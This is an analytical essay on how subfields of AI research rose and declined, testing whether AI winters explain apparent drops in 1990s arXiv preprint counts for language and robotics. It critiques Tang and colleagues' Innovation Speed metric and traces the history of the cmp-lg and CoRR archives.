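# How the subfields of AI research rose, stalled and declined, and whether AI winters explain the declines

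## The subfields, the periods and four explanations of decline

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the part of computer science that tries to make computers do what people can do but computers so far cannot, such as translating a text or recognising a face. The name comes from the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Most researchers work in one subfield, and the subfields have grown at very different speeds. In some, funding, publications or standing declined for years at a time.

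The best-known explanation for such losses is the AI winter, a period when funding for AI falls sharply and interest in it declines. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts an early use of the phrase in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). At a conference in 1984, during a boom, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which government programmes collapsed, start-ups failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists then feared. But a subfield can also shrink because its methods do not work or because a neighbouring subfield outgrows it, and sometimes it only appears to shrink because the people counting now miss some of its work.

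### The main subfields

Natural language processing deals with human language. One of its oldest tasks is translation, for instance from Russian into English, and many studies also include speech recognition in this subfield. Computer vision extracts information from images, for instance by reading the handwritten amount on a cheque. Robotics builds and controls machines that act in the physical world, such as a vacuum cleaner that finds its way round a room.

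Planning and scheduling means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and assigning actions to times and resources. A typical task is to work out the order in which a robot arm must move blocks to build a given tower. Knowledge representation is the study of how to store facts so that a program can draw conclusions from them. For example, a program that stores the facts that canaries are birds and birds have wings should be able to conclude that canaries have wings. Machine learning covers programs that improve with data, such as a filter that learns from a few thousand sorted messages to identify new spam.

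Studies draw the boundaries between subfields differently, which affects every count. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) sorted 116,813 preprints from arXiv, an online server for papers that may not yet have appeared in a journal, into nine subfields by their topic words. The nine were the six above plus information retrieval, intelligent agents (programs that act on their own, often alongside other such programs) and deep learning. A preprint could belong to several subfields, so the nine percentages add up to about 150. For example, one on sharpening images with a deep neural network counted under both computer vision and deep learning. "Robotic planning" is on the word lists for both planning and robotics. The list for information retrieval consists mostly of terms for heuristic search, the exploration of possible moves in a game or puzzle,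 though most readers would expect terms for retrieving documents.

### Three approaches, and why a task can outlive a method

In symbolic AI, a program manipulates explicit symbols, such as words or logical statements, according to rules that people write. *Between the Booms* (Haigh, 2024, Communications of the ACM) illustrates the difficulty with two sentences, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To parse them, or find each word's grammatical role, a symbolic program needs a grammar and the knowledge that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Only then can it treat "flies" as a verb in the first sentence and as part of a noun phrase in the second. An expert system is a symbolic program for a narrow task, with rules taken from human specialists. A famous example is Mycin, which Stanford researchers built to diagnose blood infections.

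Statistical methods replace hand-written rules with probabilities estimated from data. A statistical parser uses a large collection of sentences that people have already parsed to find the most probable analysis of a new one, so it needs no hand-written facts about the sentence's subject. IBM's speech researchers worked on a similar principle from the 1970s. When a sound was ambiguous, their program used how often one English word follows another to guess which word the speaker meant.

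Neural networks consist of many simple connected units, and training sets the strength, or weight, of each connection. The Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s took its input from a 400-pixel camera and passed it through a single layer of 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. Training adjusted these weights to make the outputs fit the sample images better. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers remove that limit, but they create many paths from input to output, which makes it hard to know which weights to correct. A 1986 article by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, which solves this problem by working backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

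The approaches overlap. Neural networks also fit a model to data, so they are statistical in a broad sense. The Bayesian networks that Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s attach probabilities to relationships that human experts define.

A subfield named after a task can outlive any of these approaches, because people still want the task done after researchers abandon one way of doing it. By about 1992 statistical parsing had pushed hand-written rules out of the mainstream of language research, but parsing was still needed. Computer vision went through a larger change, which a yearly count of vision papers would not show. Patrick Winston of MIT specialised in vision and machine learning, but his 1977 textbook, the most widely adopted of the early AI textbooks, never mentioned neural networks, as Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM. Both areas are now almost synonymous with neural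 networks.

Deep learning is a method, so the number of papers under that heading does show how an approach is faring. Knowledge representation is an intermediate case. It is a problem, but one that matters most to people who build symbolic systems, so a fall in its papers is better evidence of trouble for symbolic AI than a fall in papers on language would be.

### Two calendars

*Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) gives the usual periods of AI history in full. The table lists them alongside Tang and colleagues' four stages of preprints on arXiv.

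| Years | AI since 1956, on the usual dates | Stage of the arXiv record |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1974 | First boom | No data |
| 1974–1980 | First winter | No data |
| 1980–1987 | Second boom, in expert systems | No data |
| 1987–1993 | Second winter | Record begins in 1993 |
| 1993–1999 | After the second winter | Embryo stage |
| 2000–2007 | After the second winter | Stable stage |
| 2008–2013 | Revival of neural networks, most visibly from 2012 | Machine-learning stage |
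| 2014–2019 | Boom in deep learning | Deep-learning stage |

The embryo stage begins in the year the second AI winter is usually said to have ended. "Embryo" describes the state of the preprint collection; AI itself was 37 years old by then and had been through two booms. Tang and colleagues suggest that a slowdown in two subfields during this stage may reflect "the advent of an AI winter", but on the usual dates no winter began in the 1990s.

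Other dates for the second winter make the suggestion easier to defend. Kautz (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, dates it from 1988 to 2011, which covers all of the embryo and stable stages and more than half of the machine-learning stage. Haigh also describes a two-decade slump. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, ends the same winter in the mid-1990s, so it covers only the first years of the preprint record.

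Sources also disagree about the dates of the first winter. Kautz dates it from 1967 to 1977. *A brief history of AI* (2021) describes it as following funding cuts in the late 1960s and lasting until the 1980s, while Haigh (2023) argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the field as a whole had no winter in the 1970s. Authors disagree partly because they use different signs to identify a winter. Senator looks for a loss of research funding and for proposals that avoid the term AI. Haigh bases the two-decade winter on the fall in printed references to artificial intelligence, which was still going on in 2010. Funding can recover long before the term becomes popular again, so the two signs can give different end dates.

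### Count, share and growth rate

"Decline" can refer to a fall in any of three quantities. A subfield's count is the number of papers it produces in a year. Its share is that count as a percentage of all AI papers in the same record. Its growth rate is how fast the count changes.

Suppose a subfield goes from 100 papers a year to 300 while the whole field goes from 500 to 3,000. The subfield's output has tripled. Its share has fallen from 100 in 500, or 20%, to 300 in 3,000, or 10%. If the change took ten years, the subfield grew by about 12% a year and the field by about 20%. The general rule is that the share changes by the ratio of the two growth factors:

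new share ÷ old share = (300 ÷ 100) ÷ (3,000 ÷ 500) = 3 ÷ 6 = ½

A subfield loses share whenever it grows more slowly than the field, even if it is growing fast. Its growth rate can also fall while it adds as many papers as before. If it publishes 100, then 200, then 300 papers, its growth rate drops from 100% to 50%. A chart of growth rates would show a steep fall even though the subfield was at its largest.

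A count without its total can mislead in the other direction. Senator searched the proceedings of the main American AI conference for titles that mention large language models, the neural networks trained on huge quantities of text that underlie today's chatbots. The search found two papers in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Calculating their share would require the total number of papers at each conference, and these counts don't show whether papers on planning or vision became fewer.

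When categories overlap, one paper can count under both vision and deep learning, so both subfields' shares can rise at the same time.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation of a decline is that the approach failed. *A brief history of AI* gives this as one cause of the first winter, along with funding cuts. Early programs solved toy problems by combining simple steps, but many real problems were intractable, meaning that the number of possible combinations grows too fast for any computer to try them all. If this explanation is right, the method should vanish from the literature and the task should return with another method, as parsing did.

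A method's disappearance is weaker evidence against it than it looks, though. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences, saying that no attempt had succeeded. Researchers lost faith in the approach, yet thirty years later, with more layers, more data and far more computing power, neural networks were winning image recognition competitions. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) links both winters to theorems about the limits of the methods of the day, but it also cautions that these limits made AI vulnerable and did not cause the winters by themselves.

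An AI winter slows research by reducing its funding. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that early AI was unusually vulnerable to cuts, because a few well-connected laboratories did much of the work on large, expensive computers and had little to sell to anyone except government agencies. When grants become scarce, laboratories take on fewer doctoral students and junior researchers, and some years later fewer papers appear. Sponsors who have lost patience with AI in general also cut the parts that work. A winter should therefore make many subfields decline together, including those with successful methods, and should do so in the places where sponsors cut. Speech recognition is a good test, since it progressed well in the 1980s under DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, while other projects in the same programme disappointed. South Korea is a useful comparison because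 AI funding and publications rose steadily there in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Even if funding was cut, the cuts may have been uneven. According to Senator, research funders during the second winter tended to favour specific applications, such as image understanding, language processing and planning, over general approaches to AI. Those subfields could have held steady, or even gained, while others lost funding. Because papers appear some time after the grants that fund them, cuts made in 1990 could also explain a dip in 1994, though a dip that began in 1999 would be harder to explain that way.

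Displacement occurs when a subfield loses share because another subfield grew faster or drew away its people and money. Usually the subfield's share falls but its count of papers does not, as in the worked example. If enough planning researchers take up deep learning, however, the count of planning papers may fall too, and the curve will look like the effect of a winter. The difference is that the rest of the field grows during displacement and stalls or shrinks in a winter.

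The last possibility is that a subfield only appears to decline because of how its work is recorded or labelled. Researchers may stop posting to one server, or their papers may be classified under another category. For AI, the most important example is relabelling. In 1984 McDermott described a worst case in which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else", and many researchers later did. In the 1990s companies sold the basic idea of the expert system as "business logic". Labels were inconsistent even when AI was doing well. DARPA classed its 1970s speech recognition programme as AI, while IBM did not consider its own speech research to be AI, as Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM.

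If a decline appears only because a record is faulty, it should be absent from records that don't share the fault. Two databases searched for the words "artificial intelligence" will both miss the renamed work, so their agreement doesn't show that the decline was real. Membership lists, grant files and the papers of specialist conferences are better checks, because people can stop using the term AI and still attend a meeting on speech or vision.

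More than one of these explanations can apply to the same decline. Expert systems, for example, were brittle and expensive to maintain, which is a failure of the approach. Sponsors and investors then withdrew from AI more widely, and rule-based automation continued inside ordinary business software, where it would not appear in a count of AI papers.

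## Preprint counts from the embryo stage to deep learning

Distinguishing these explanations requires counts for each subfield over many years, and Tang and colleagues produced counts starting in 1993. On 6 February 2020 they downloaded the records of all preprints in eight arXiv categories: artificial intelligence, language, computer vision, machine learning (apparently what they mean by "machine reading"), neural and evolutionary computing, robotics, multiagent systems and information retrieval. Each record included the title, abstract, authors and submission time, accurate to the second. After removing duplicates, they had 117,509 preprints.

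Tang and colleagues then looked up each preprint in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to get its citations and topic words. They dropped the 696 preprints (0.6%) that Semantic Scholar lacked, which left 116,813 preprints by 157,856 authors. They published the results in the *Journal of Informetrics* in September 2020.

The collection starts very small, as their rough figures for each stage show.

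| Stage | Preprints a year | Days with at least one preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo, 1993–1999 | About 100 | 27% |
| Stable, 2000–2007 | 100 to 1,000 | 48% |
| Machine learning, 2008–2013 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 92% |
| Deep learning, 2014–2019 | About 10,000 | 100% |

The dates of the stages come from textbooks and earlier studies, so a new stage does not necessarily mark a change in the counts. Only 1,498 of the authors in the data posted an AI preprint before 2000. In 2019 alone, researchers posted 33,396 preprints, 29% of the total, so figures for the whole period mostly describe the late 2010s.

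Tang and colleagues warn that arXiv covers a different part of the literature than databases such as Scopus and Web of Science do. Some conferences also discouraged preprints. KDD, a large data-mining conference, asked authors for its 2019 meeting not to post their papers before the review decision. A subfield whose main conference has such a rule will look smaller on arXiv than it is.

### The size of each subfield

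The table gives the nine subfields in order of size. The last column covers only the 18,897 authors with more than five preprints.

| Subfield | Preprints, 1993–2019 | Share of preprints | Share of authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 76,106 | 65.2% | 49.7% |
| Deep learning | 37,925 | 32.5% | 46.7% |
| Computer vision | 27,228 | 23.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural language processing | 16,126 | 13.8% | 30.4% |
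| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 6,319 | 5.4% | 22.4% |
| Planning and scheduling | 5,086 | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| Intelligent agents | 2,571 | 2.2% | 12.4% |
| Information retrieval | 2,514 | 2.2% | 13.7% |
| Robotics | 1,540 | 1.3% | 7.1% |

The shares add up to about 150%, so the average preprint has about one and a half labels. Machine learning covers almost two thirds of the collection, partly because its word list includes general terms such as "classification", "clustering" and "neural network".

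Planning has 4% of the preprints but 21% of the authors, largely because of how Tang and colleagues assigned people to subfields. They counted an author under a subfield if its share of that author's preprints was above the average for all authors. If the average for planning is close to its 4.4% share of preprints, an author with 20 preprints needs only one on planning to be counted. The column is better read as the share of authors who have done some work in a subfield than as the share who specialise in it.

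On this generous measure, 87% of the authors worked in at least two subfields. A researcher who already publishes on both planning and deep learning can shift effort between them without leaving AI, so displacement could take much of a subfield's labour even while the number of AI researchers keeps growing. Tang and colleagues point out that the data cover only people who write papers, and so miss much of the talent in companies.

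### How a preprint gets its labels

Tang and colleagues defined the subfields by collecting the topic words that Semantic Scholar attached to the arXiv preprints and sorting them into nine lists. A preprint belongs to every subfield whose list contains one of its topic words. They did not use arXiv's own subject categories, which authors choose when they submit, because those categories follow a 1998 classification of computing that had no entry for deep learning or knowledge representation.

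The labels therefore depend on software. *Construction of the Literature Graph in Semantic Scholar* (Ammar, Groeneveld and colleagues, 2018) describes how the search engine identified the concepts in a paper at that time. The topic words probably came from this system or a successor. The software reads only the title and abstract. It picks out phrases that may name a concept and links each one to an entry in a knowledge base, which for computer science comes from Wikipedia. For instance, in a sentence about a database of facts, it should link "ILP" to inductive logic programming, not integer linear programming.

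In a test on 500 papers, human judges accepted between 91.5% and 98.4% of the computer science concepts the software identified, depending on the method. Ammar and colleagues did not measure how many concepts the software missed, but they acknowledge a large gap in coverage because new concepts appear in papers faster than in the knowledge base. The software therefore probably assigns few wrong labels but may miss many concepts.

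The word lists cause larger problems. Most of the robotics list concerns motion planning and control, with terms such as "robot control" and "sliding mode control". It also includes "air traffic control" and "flow control", which appear in many papers that don't involve robots. The printed list has no terms for grasping objects or mapping a building, both standard robotics problems. All the printed lists end in "etc.", so the full versions may be longer.

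A comparison with arXiv's own categories suggests that the robotics label misses most of the subfield. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, part of a yearly series from Stanford University, counted 2,571 preprints in arXiv's robotics category in 2020, 35.8% more than the year before, which puts 2019 at about 1,890. Tang and colleagues downloaded this same category, yet they label only 1,540 preprints as robotics across all 27 years. Their robotics curve actually tracks motion planning and control.

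The information retrieval label is also misleading, because the terms listed under it are for heuristic search. A paper on web search engines would match none of the printed terms, and "recommender systems", which many readers would file under information retrieval, is on the machine learning list. The 2.2% share therefore mainly measures the use of heuristic search, one of the oldest techniques of symbolic AI.

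Planning and robotics share the terms "evolutionary robotics" and "robotic planning", so their curves are not independent. If papers on robotic planning became scarcer, both curves would fall, and a reader might count one change twice.

Knowledge representation has a similar overlap with deep learning. Both lists include "Word2Vec", a 2013 method that uses a neural network to turn words into lists of numbers. Preprints on neural networks can therefore raise the count for knowledge representation in the later stages, which makes that count a poorer guide to symbolic AI.

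The language list may undercount papers from the early years. The printed version includes "sentiment analysis" and "text classification" but not "parsing" or "grammar". Of the 21 language preprints arXiv lists for August 1994, four have "parsing" or "parser" in the title. If the full list lacks these words too, the count will have missed some language papers from the 1990s.

### What Innovation Speed measures

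Tang and colleagues measure pace with two linked indicators. The Average Time Interval is the average gap between one preprint and the next in a given year, and Innovation Speed is 1 divided by that gap. For a year with n preprints, submitted at times x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the formula is:

Average Time Interval = [(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)] ÷ (n − 1)

Every date except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel. Take three preprints submitted at hours 10, 30 and 100 of the year. The gaps are 20 and 70 hours, which add up to 90, and so does 100 − 10. The date of the middle preprint makes no difference. The formulas simplify to:

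Average Time Interval = (xₙ − x₁) ÷ (n − 1)

Innovation Speed = (n − 1) ÷ (xₙ − x₁)

In a busy year, the first preprint arrives just after the year starts and the last just before it ends, so xₙ − x₁ is close to 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Innovation Speed is therefore about the yearly count divided by 8,760. The 33,396 preprints in 2019 had 33,395 gaps between them, which gives 33,395 ÷ 8,760 = 3.81 preprints an hour. Tang and colleagues report 3.817 because they divided 1 by the rounded interval of 0.262 hours.

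The exact submission times therefore add almost nothing to a yearly count. A fall in Innovation Speed normally means fewer preprints appeared that year. The metric does not measure how quickly researchers work or how much their results improve.

The formula also converts the published speeds back into numbers of papers. In 1994 an AI preprint arrived every 39 hours, or about 225 in the year. The speed in 2019 was more than 148 times as high, equivalent to growth of 22% a year for 25 years. Elsewhere Tang and colleagues mention fewer than 30 submissions a year at about the same date, but the higher figure is more plausible because arXiv's page *Article statistics for 1995* lists 254 computer science articles for that year.

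They also write that the number of preprints has grown roughly tenfold every six years. At that rate, the number would have grown almost 15,000-fold over 25 years, instead of 148-fold. The rate fits the 2010s much better. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, AI papers on arXiv increased more than twenty-fold between 2010 and 2019, or tenfold about every seven years.

The most striking number in the study concerns deep learning, whose preprints appeared "over 1,064 times faster" in 2019 than in 1994. The speed was 0.0014 an hour in 1994 and 1.49 in 2019:

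- 1994: 0.0014 × 8,760 ≈ 12 preprints
- 2019: 1.49 × 8,760 ≈ 13,000 preprints

The multiple depends on a count of a dozen papers, so it would be about 1,190 with 11 papers or 1,000 with 13. Few researchers used the term "deep learning" in 1994, but the word list includes older kinds of neural network, such as recurrent networks and Boltzmann machines, so the label can cover work from before the name became popular.

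The 2019 figure is uncertain too. Tang and colleagues also write that a deep learning preprint appeared every 0.87 hours, or 1.15 an hour, which would reduce the multiple to about 820. Their two figures for machine learning in 2019, one preprint every 0.513 hours and 2.712 an hour, don't match either. Deep learning clearly grew enormously, but a four-digit multiple looks more exact than it is.

The indicator has a more serious fault for small subfields. If a subfield has only four preprints in a year and they span one month (730 hours), its Innovation Speed is 3 ÷ 730, or 0.0041 per hour, the same as for a subfield with 37 preprints spread over the whole year. With a single preprint, the speed is undefined because there is no gap to measure. The problem disappears once a subfield has a steady flow of papers, but several of the nine subfields had very few in the embryo stage.

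Tang and colleagues use the same method to measure how quickly new authors enter the field. They count an author as new in the year of his or her first AI preprint on arXiv. In 2019 there were 46,097 new authors, or 5.26 an hour. A third indicator, Update Speed, divides the number of versions of a preprint by the time between its first and last version. In 2019 a new version appeared about every 41 days on average.

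Preprints also seem to have been cited sooner. The average time to a first citation fell from around 1.5 years in the stable stage to less than three months in 2019. Part of that drop occurred because the study came out in 2020, so its average for 2019 could not include preprints that were first cited two years after they appeared.

### Which subfields rose and which fell

Innovation Speed and the number of new authors per year both rose over the whole period in all nine subfields, including planning and knowledge representation. No subfield in this record shrank steadily from the 1990s to 2019, so the declines to explain are either temporary falls or losses of rank and share.

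Language was the fastest-growing subfield in the embryo stage. This is unsurprising, since arXiv's computer science listing, *Authors and titles for August 1994* (1994), has 24 entries and the language listing with the same title has 21. Computer vision overtook language in the machine-learning stage, and deep learning overtook it in the deep-learning stage. By then the three fastest-growing subfields were machine learning, deep learning and vision, in that order.

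But language research grew quickly even as other subfields overtook it. Using arXiv's own categories, AI Index found that language preprints increased almost sixty-fold between 2010 and 2019, against a little over twenty-fold for AI as a whole, so language's share of AI preprints nearly tripled. Robotics grew more than thirty-fold, so its share rose as well. Language trailed because it had started the decade far behind vision, which was the largest category from 2014 until machine learning passed it in 2019.

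The result for planning and scheduling looks more like a real decline, since its speed first fell and then rose. Tang and colleagues interpret this as the rise and fall of planning research. However, they report the pattern only for high-impact preprints (the 20% with the most citations), not for planning preprints as a whole.

The early numbers of high-impact preprints are also very low. In 1994 one appeared every 67 days across all of AI, or five or six in the year. Planning could have had only a few of these, and whether it had two or none in a given year depended on chance and on which researchers happened to use arXiv. Such a small sample is weak evidence that planning went through a crisis.

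Growth in high-impact preprints slowed during the last stage in every subfield except deep learning. This would be consistent with deep learning displacing other work, but the citation measure alone could produce a similar slowdown. Tang and colleagues ranked preprints from all years in one list by total citations, and they describe no correction for age. A paper on planning from late 2019 had only months to collect citations before they assembled the data, while one from 2012 had more than seven years. The disadvantage would be smaller for deep learning papers, because so many new papers were appearing that could cite them.

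The remaining decline, a fall in the speeds of language and robotics during the embryo stage, is the only one that Tang and colleagues connect with an AI winter. They write that it "may indicate the failure of traditional AI" as well as a winter, but these explanations predict different things. If symbolic methods had failed, knowledge representation should have suffered at least as much as language, but Tang and colleagues do not report an early fall in that subfield. A winter should have affected most subfields, and they name only two.

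They cite *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008) for the winter, a three-page article by Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. In the abstract, Hendler asks whether AI is heading for another winter and answers "Not if we take action now." The abstract is about a winter that might come after 2008 and contains no data on the 1990s.

Tang and colleagues show the fall in a chart but do not state its size or the years in which it happened. The numbers for robotics must be tiny. If robotics had the same 1.3% share in 1994 as in the whole collection, it had about three preprints that year, and losing one or two would look like a collapse. Language had many more preprints, but they arrived irregularly, since the total for all of computer science on arXiv fell from 50 articles in May 1995 to five in September.

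Tang and colleagues did not investigate what caused the changes in speed. They list this as one of the study's limitations and leave it to future work. They also ask readers to treat the findings as describing only this dataset.

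## Do the preprint declines of the 1990s show an AI winter?

The 1990s declines in language and robotics preprints are poor evidence of an AI winter. Few AI researchers used arXiv at the time, and most of those who did worked on language, so changes in who posted papers can account for both declines.

The preprint record starts in 1993, so it has no counts from before the second AI winter to compare with the 1990s. At most, it could show a long aftermath. Attendance at AI conferences kept falling until about 1999, and Kautz dates the end of the winter to 2011, which gives some support for a long aftermath. But funding cuts reach the literature gradually, so an aftermath should appear as a slow decline across many subfields. The preprint counts instead jump from month to month, and the largest jumps match events on the server.

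### How AI papers reached arXiv

arXiv began in 1991 as a server for high-energy physics papers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Language researchers got their own archive there in April 1994, under the name cmp-lg. Shieber (1994), in *Computation and Language E-Preprint Server*, invited papers on computational linguistics, natural language processing and speech, and asked colleagues to pass the word to their students.

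The archive's first users were a small group. *Authors and titles for April 1994* lists eleven language papers, and three sets of authors supplied eight of them. Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, wrote or co-wrote four, Gosse Bouma and Gertjan van Noord wrote two, and a group around Mary Dalrymple at Xerox wrote two.

Researchers in the rest of computer science had no such archive. They put papers on personal pages, departmental sites and servers that only insiders knew about, according to the Computing Research Association's announcement *Computing Research Repository for Computer Science* (1998). In May 1997 a committee of the ACM, the main society for computing researchers, began planning a common repository. It opened in September 1998 as the Computing Research Repository (CoRR), which absorbed cmp-lg and is still arXiv's computer science section.

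The opening list of subjects included robotics, computer vision and learning. It covered all eight arXiv categories that Tang and colleagues downloaded except multiagent systems. These categories were open for only the last 16 months of the 84-month embryo stage, so a robotics preprint with an earlier date must have come in through another archive or been added later.

### Computer science articles on arXiv, 1993 to 1999

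The table covers all of computer science, not just AI. Its yearly totals come from arXiv's *Article statistics for 1994*, *Article statistics for 1995*, *Article statistics for 1997* and *Article statistics for 1998*. The figures for 1996 and 1999 are estimates.

| Year | Articles | Examples of monthly counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Very few | 5 in July, 2 in August, 2 in October |
| 1994 | 239 | 1 in March, 42 in June |
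| 1995 | 254 | 50 in May, 5 in September |
| 1996 | About 160 | 6 in February, 25 in August |
| 1997 | 185 | 6 in January, 31 in June |
| 1998 | 317 | 2 in February, 129 in September |
| 1999 | About 450 to 530 | 37 in February, 52 in July |

The 1996 estimate extends the average of four monthly listings to the full year. Those listings range from six entries in *Authors and titles for February 1996* (1996) to 25 in *Authors and titles for August 1996* (1996). For 1999, *Authors and titles for February 1999* (1999) and *Authors and titles for July 1999* (1999) suggest a total of about 530. In *A response to the commentaries on CoRR*, Halpern accepted a critic's count of roughly 1,600 papers in the whole repository by December 1999. Halpern had chaired the committee that planned the repository, so he had no reason to accept a low number unless it was right. Subtracting the earlier years' papers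 leaves about 450 for 1999.

The main fall happened in the middle of 1995. The server gained about 29 computer science articles a month from May 1994 to June 1995, and about 11 a month in the second half of 1995. The monthly count fell by nine tenths between May and September 1995, and no funding cut could reduce a research field's output that much in four months.

The conference calendar is a more likely cause of the spring peak. The first paper listed in *Authors and titles for May 1995* (1995) has the note "To appear in ACL-95", the year's main conference on computational linguistics. Authors had more finished papers to share in the months before the meeting than in the months after it.

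The count jumped to 129 in September 1998 because the general section opened that month, then dropped to 28 in October. A reader who saw only the curve might mistake this for a boom and a collapse.

### How much of the record was about language

The next table compares the number of language entries with the total number of computer science entries in five months before the general section opened. The later language counts come from *Authors and titles for cs.CL in Nov 1995*, *Authors and titles for December 1995* (1995) and *Authors and titles for October 1996* (1996).

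| Month | All computer science | Language | Language share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1994 | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| August 1994 | 24 | 21 | 88% |
| November 1995 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| December 1995 | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| October 1996 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Total | 68 | 50 | 74% |

Two versions of arXiv's page for 1998 allow a separate estimate of the share of language papers. The current version counts 103 articles from January to August, while an older copy of *Article statistics for 1998* counts only 18. Most of the other 85 are probably language papers, because arXiv used to treat papers in cmp-lg as cross-lists, or papers from one archive that also appear in another. The older listing for November 1995 labels all seven of its papers this way. However, the number of cross-lists fell by only 60 between the two versions, so reclassified language papers may not account for all 85. Language papers would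 then make up between 58% (60 of 103) and 83% (85 of 103) of the articles for those months.

If roughly three quarters of the 930 or so articles from April 1994 to August 1998 were language papers, there were about 700 of them, more than two fifths of everything in the repository at the end of 1999. The posting habits of this one small community therefore largely determine the curve for AI as a whole.

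The old treatment of cmp-lg may also explain why Tang and colleagues give two conflicting figures for AI preprints in 1994, about 225 and fewer than 30. If nine tenths of that year's articles were about language, as they were in April and August, leaving out cmp-lg would reduce the higher figure to roughly the lower one.

### The AI category and its journal

arXiv's artificial intelligence category looks older than it is. Both papers in *Authors and titles for August 1993* (1993) are from the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), whose first volume appeared that year. So are both AI papers in *Authors and titles for August 1995* (1995) and all three in *Authors and titles for December 1996* (1996).

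Nobody could have posted these articles to the computer science section at the time, because it did not exist yet. Halpern says JAIR had agreed to put all its papers in the repository, so the journal or arXiv probably added the old ones after 1998. The submission times support this. In a copy of arXiv's records on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, JAIR articles from May 1996 have a submission time of exactly midnight on May 1. Another copy there gives the same kind of date for the first AI articles of August 1993.

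Artificial dates make Innovation Speed even less reliable for small subfields. If a subfield's only two papers in a year came from the same month of JAIR, the gap between their dates would be zero and the speed would be undefined.

JAIR's output was also steady. ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, lists 28 articles under *JAIR 1996* and 28 under *JAIR 1999*. Many of the journal's articles were about logic programs, search and reasoning under uncertainty, so it probably supplied much of the early record for knowledge representation.

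This weakens the objection that knowledge representation, unlike language, shows no early fall. A journal that publishes about the same number of articles each year would keep its curve level even if researchers were leaving the subject, so the apparent stability of knowledge representation is no better evidence than the apparent decline of language.

### How few papers it takes to move a curve

The language subfield probably had about 140 preprints in 1997, or three quarters of that year's 185 articles. Losing three dozen would have cut its yearly count by about a quarter. If the subfield had its usual 13.8% share in 2019, it had roughly 4,600 preprints that year, and the same loss would have cut the count by less than 1%.

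The opening of cmp-lg partway through 1994 creates a further problem. Suppose 200 language papers arrived between mid-April and the end of December 1994, a period of 6,240 hours, and another 200 arrived over the whole of 1995:

- 1994: 199 ÷ 6,240 = 0.032 preprints an hour
- 1995: 199 ÷ 8,760 = 0.023 preprints an hour

Innovation Speed falls by 29%, though the number of papers is the same in both years. A single language paper dated early January 1994 would remove almost all of the fall, because it would stretch the first period to nearly a full year. The decline is therefore weak evidence about funding.

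Robotics had far fewer papers, perhaps three a year in the mid-1990s. If papers arrive independently at an average of three a year, the chance of getting one or none in a given year is:

e⁻³ × (1 + 3) ≈ 0.20

That is one year in five. Over the six years from 1994 to 1999, the chance of at least one such year is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. An "evident decline" in robotics was therefore likely to appear even if the research had not changed.

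One group's decision could also produce a sudden rise in preprints. In March 2000 the organisers of a workshop on nonmonotonic reasoning, a branch of symbolic AI in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions, were putting their proceedings on the server. Halpern counted 66 submissions to the whole repository in the first 15 days of that month. *Article statistics for 2000* gives 88 articles for March, compared with 22 in each of February and April. On a monthly chart, symbolic AI would seem to grow sharply and then decline within a few weeks.

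### Papers published elsewhere

If language research shrank in the mid-1990s, its conferences and journals should have published fewer papers. The ACL Anthology, the online library of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is a good source for checking this because it includes papers whether or not they were posted to arXiv. NLPExplorer, a website that indexes this literature, gives paper counts for the main venues.

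NLPExplorer's *ACL 1995* lists 57 papers from the association's annual conference, and its *EACL 1995* lists 46 from the European conference. The journal *Computational Linguistics* stayed almost the same size, with 56 items in 1992, during the winter, and 55 in 1995, two years after the winter is usually said to have ended, according to NLPExplorer's *CL 1992* and *CL 1995*.

This is a weak test because the items include book reviews, and because editors and conference organisers can keep a publication the same size while submissions fall. Two years of one journal also cannot rule out a dip in 1996 or 1997. Still, these venues show no sign of a collapse like the one on the server in the summer of 1995.

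The comparison for robotics mostly shows how little of the field arXiv covered. The handful of preprints from the 1990s is too small to represent a field of that size. *ICRA 1998*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, shows that the proceedings of the 1998 IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation run past page 2,780. At about six pages a paper, that is more than 460 papers from one meeting. Even for 2010, *Authors and titles for 2010* lists only 70 papers in arXiv's robotics category for the whole year.

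### The best case for a winter

Language research best supports Tang and colleagues' interpretation, because its decline on the server lasted. Computer science articles averaged about 15 a month in 1997 and 13 a month from January to August 1998, down from 29 a month in the archive's first year. If the conference calendar fully explained the decline, the summer peaks should have returned to their old height, but the highest month of 1997 had 31 articles, compared with 42 in June 1994 and 50 in May 1995.

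The subjects of the early papers also fit the suggestion that "traditional AI" was failing. Most of the eleven language papers from April 1994 are about formal grammars, logic or rule-based parsing. Only one title mentions a corpus, a collection of real text that statistical methods need, although these methods were already taking over language research. If researchers working on hand-written grammars were losing grants or changing subject, they would have had fewer papers to post. Attendance at AI conferences was also falling that decade.

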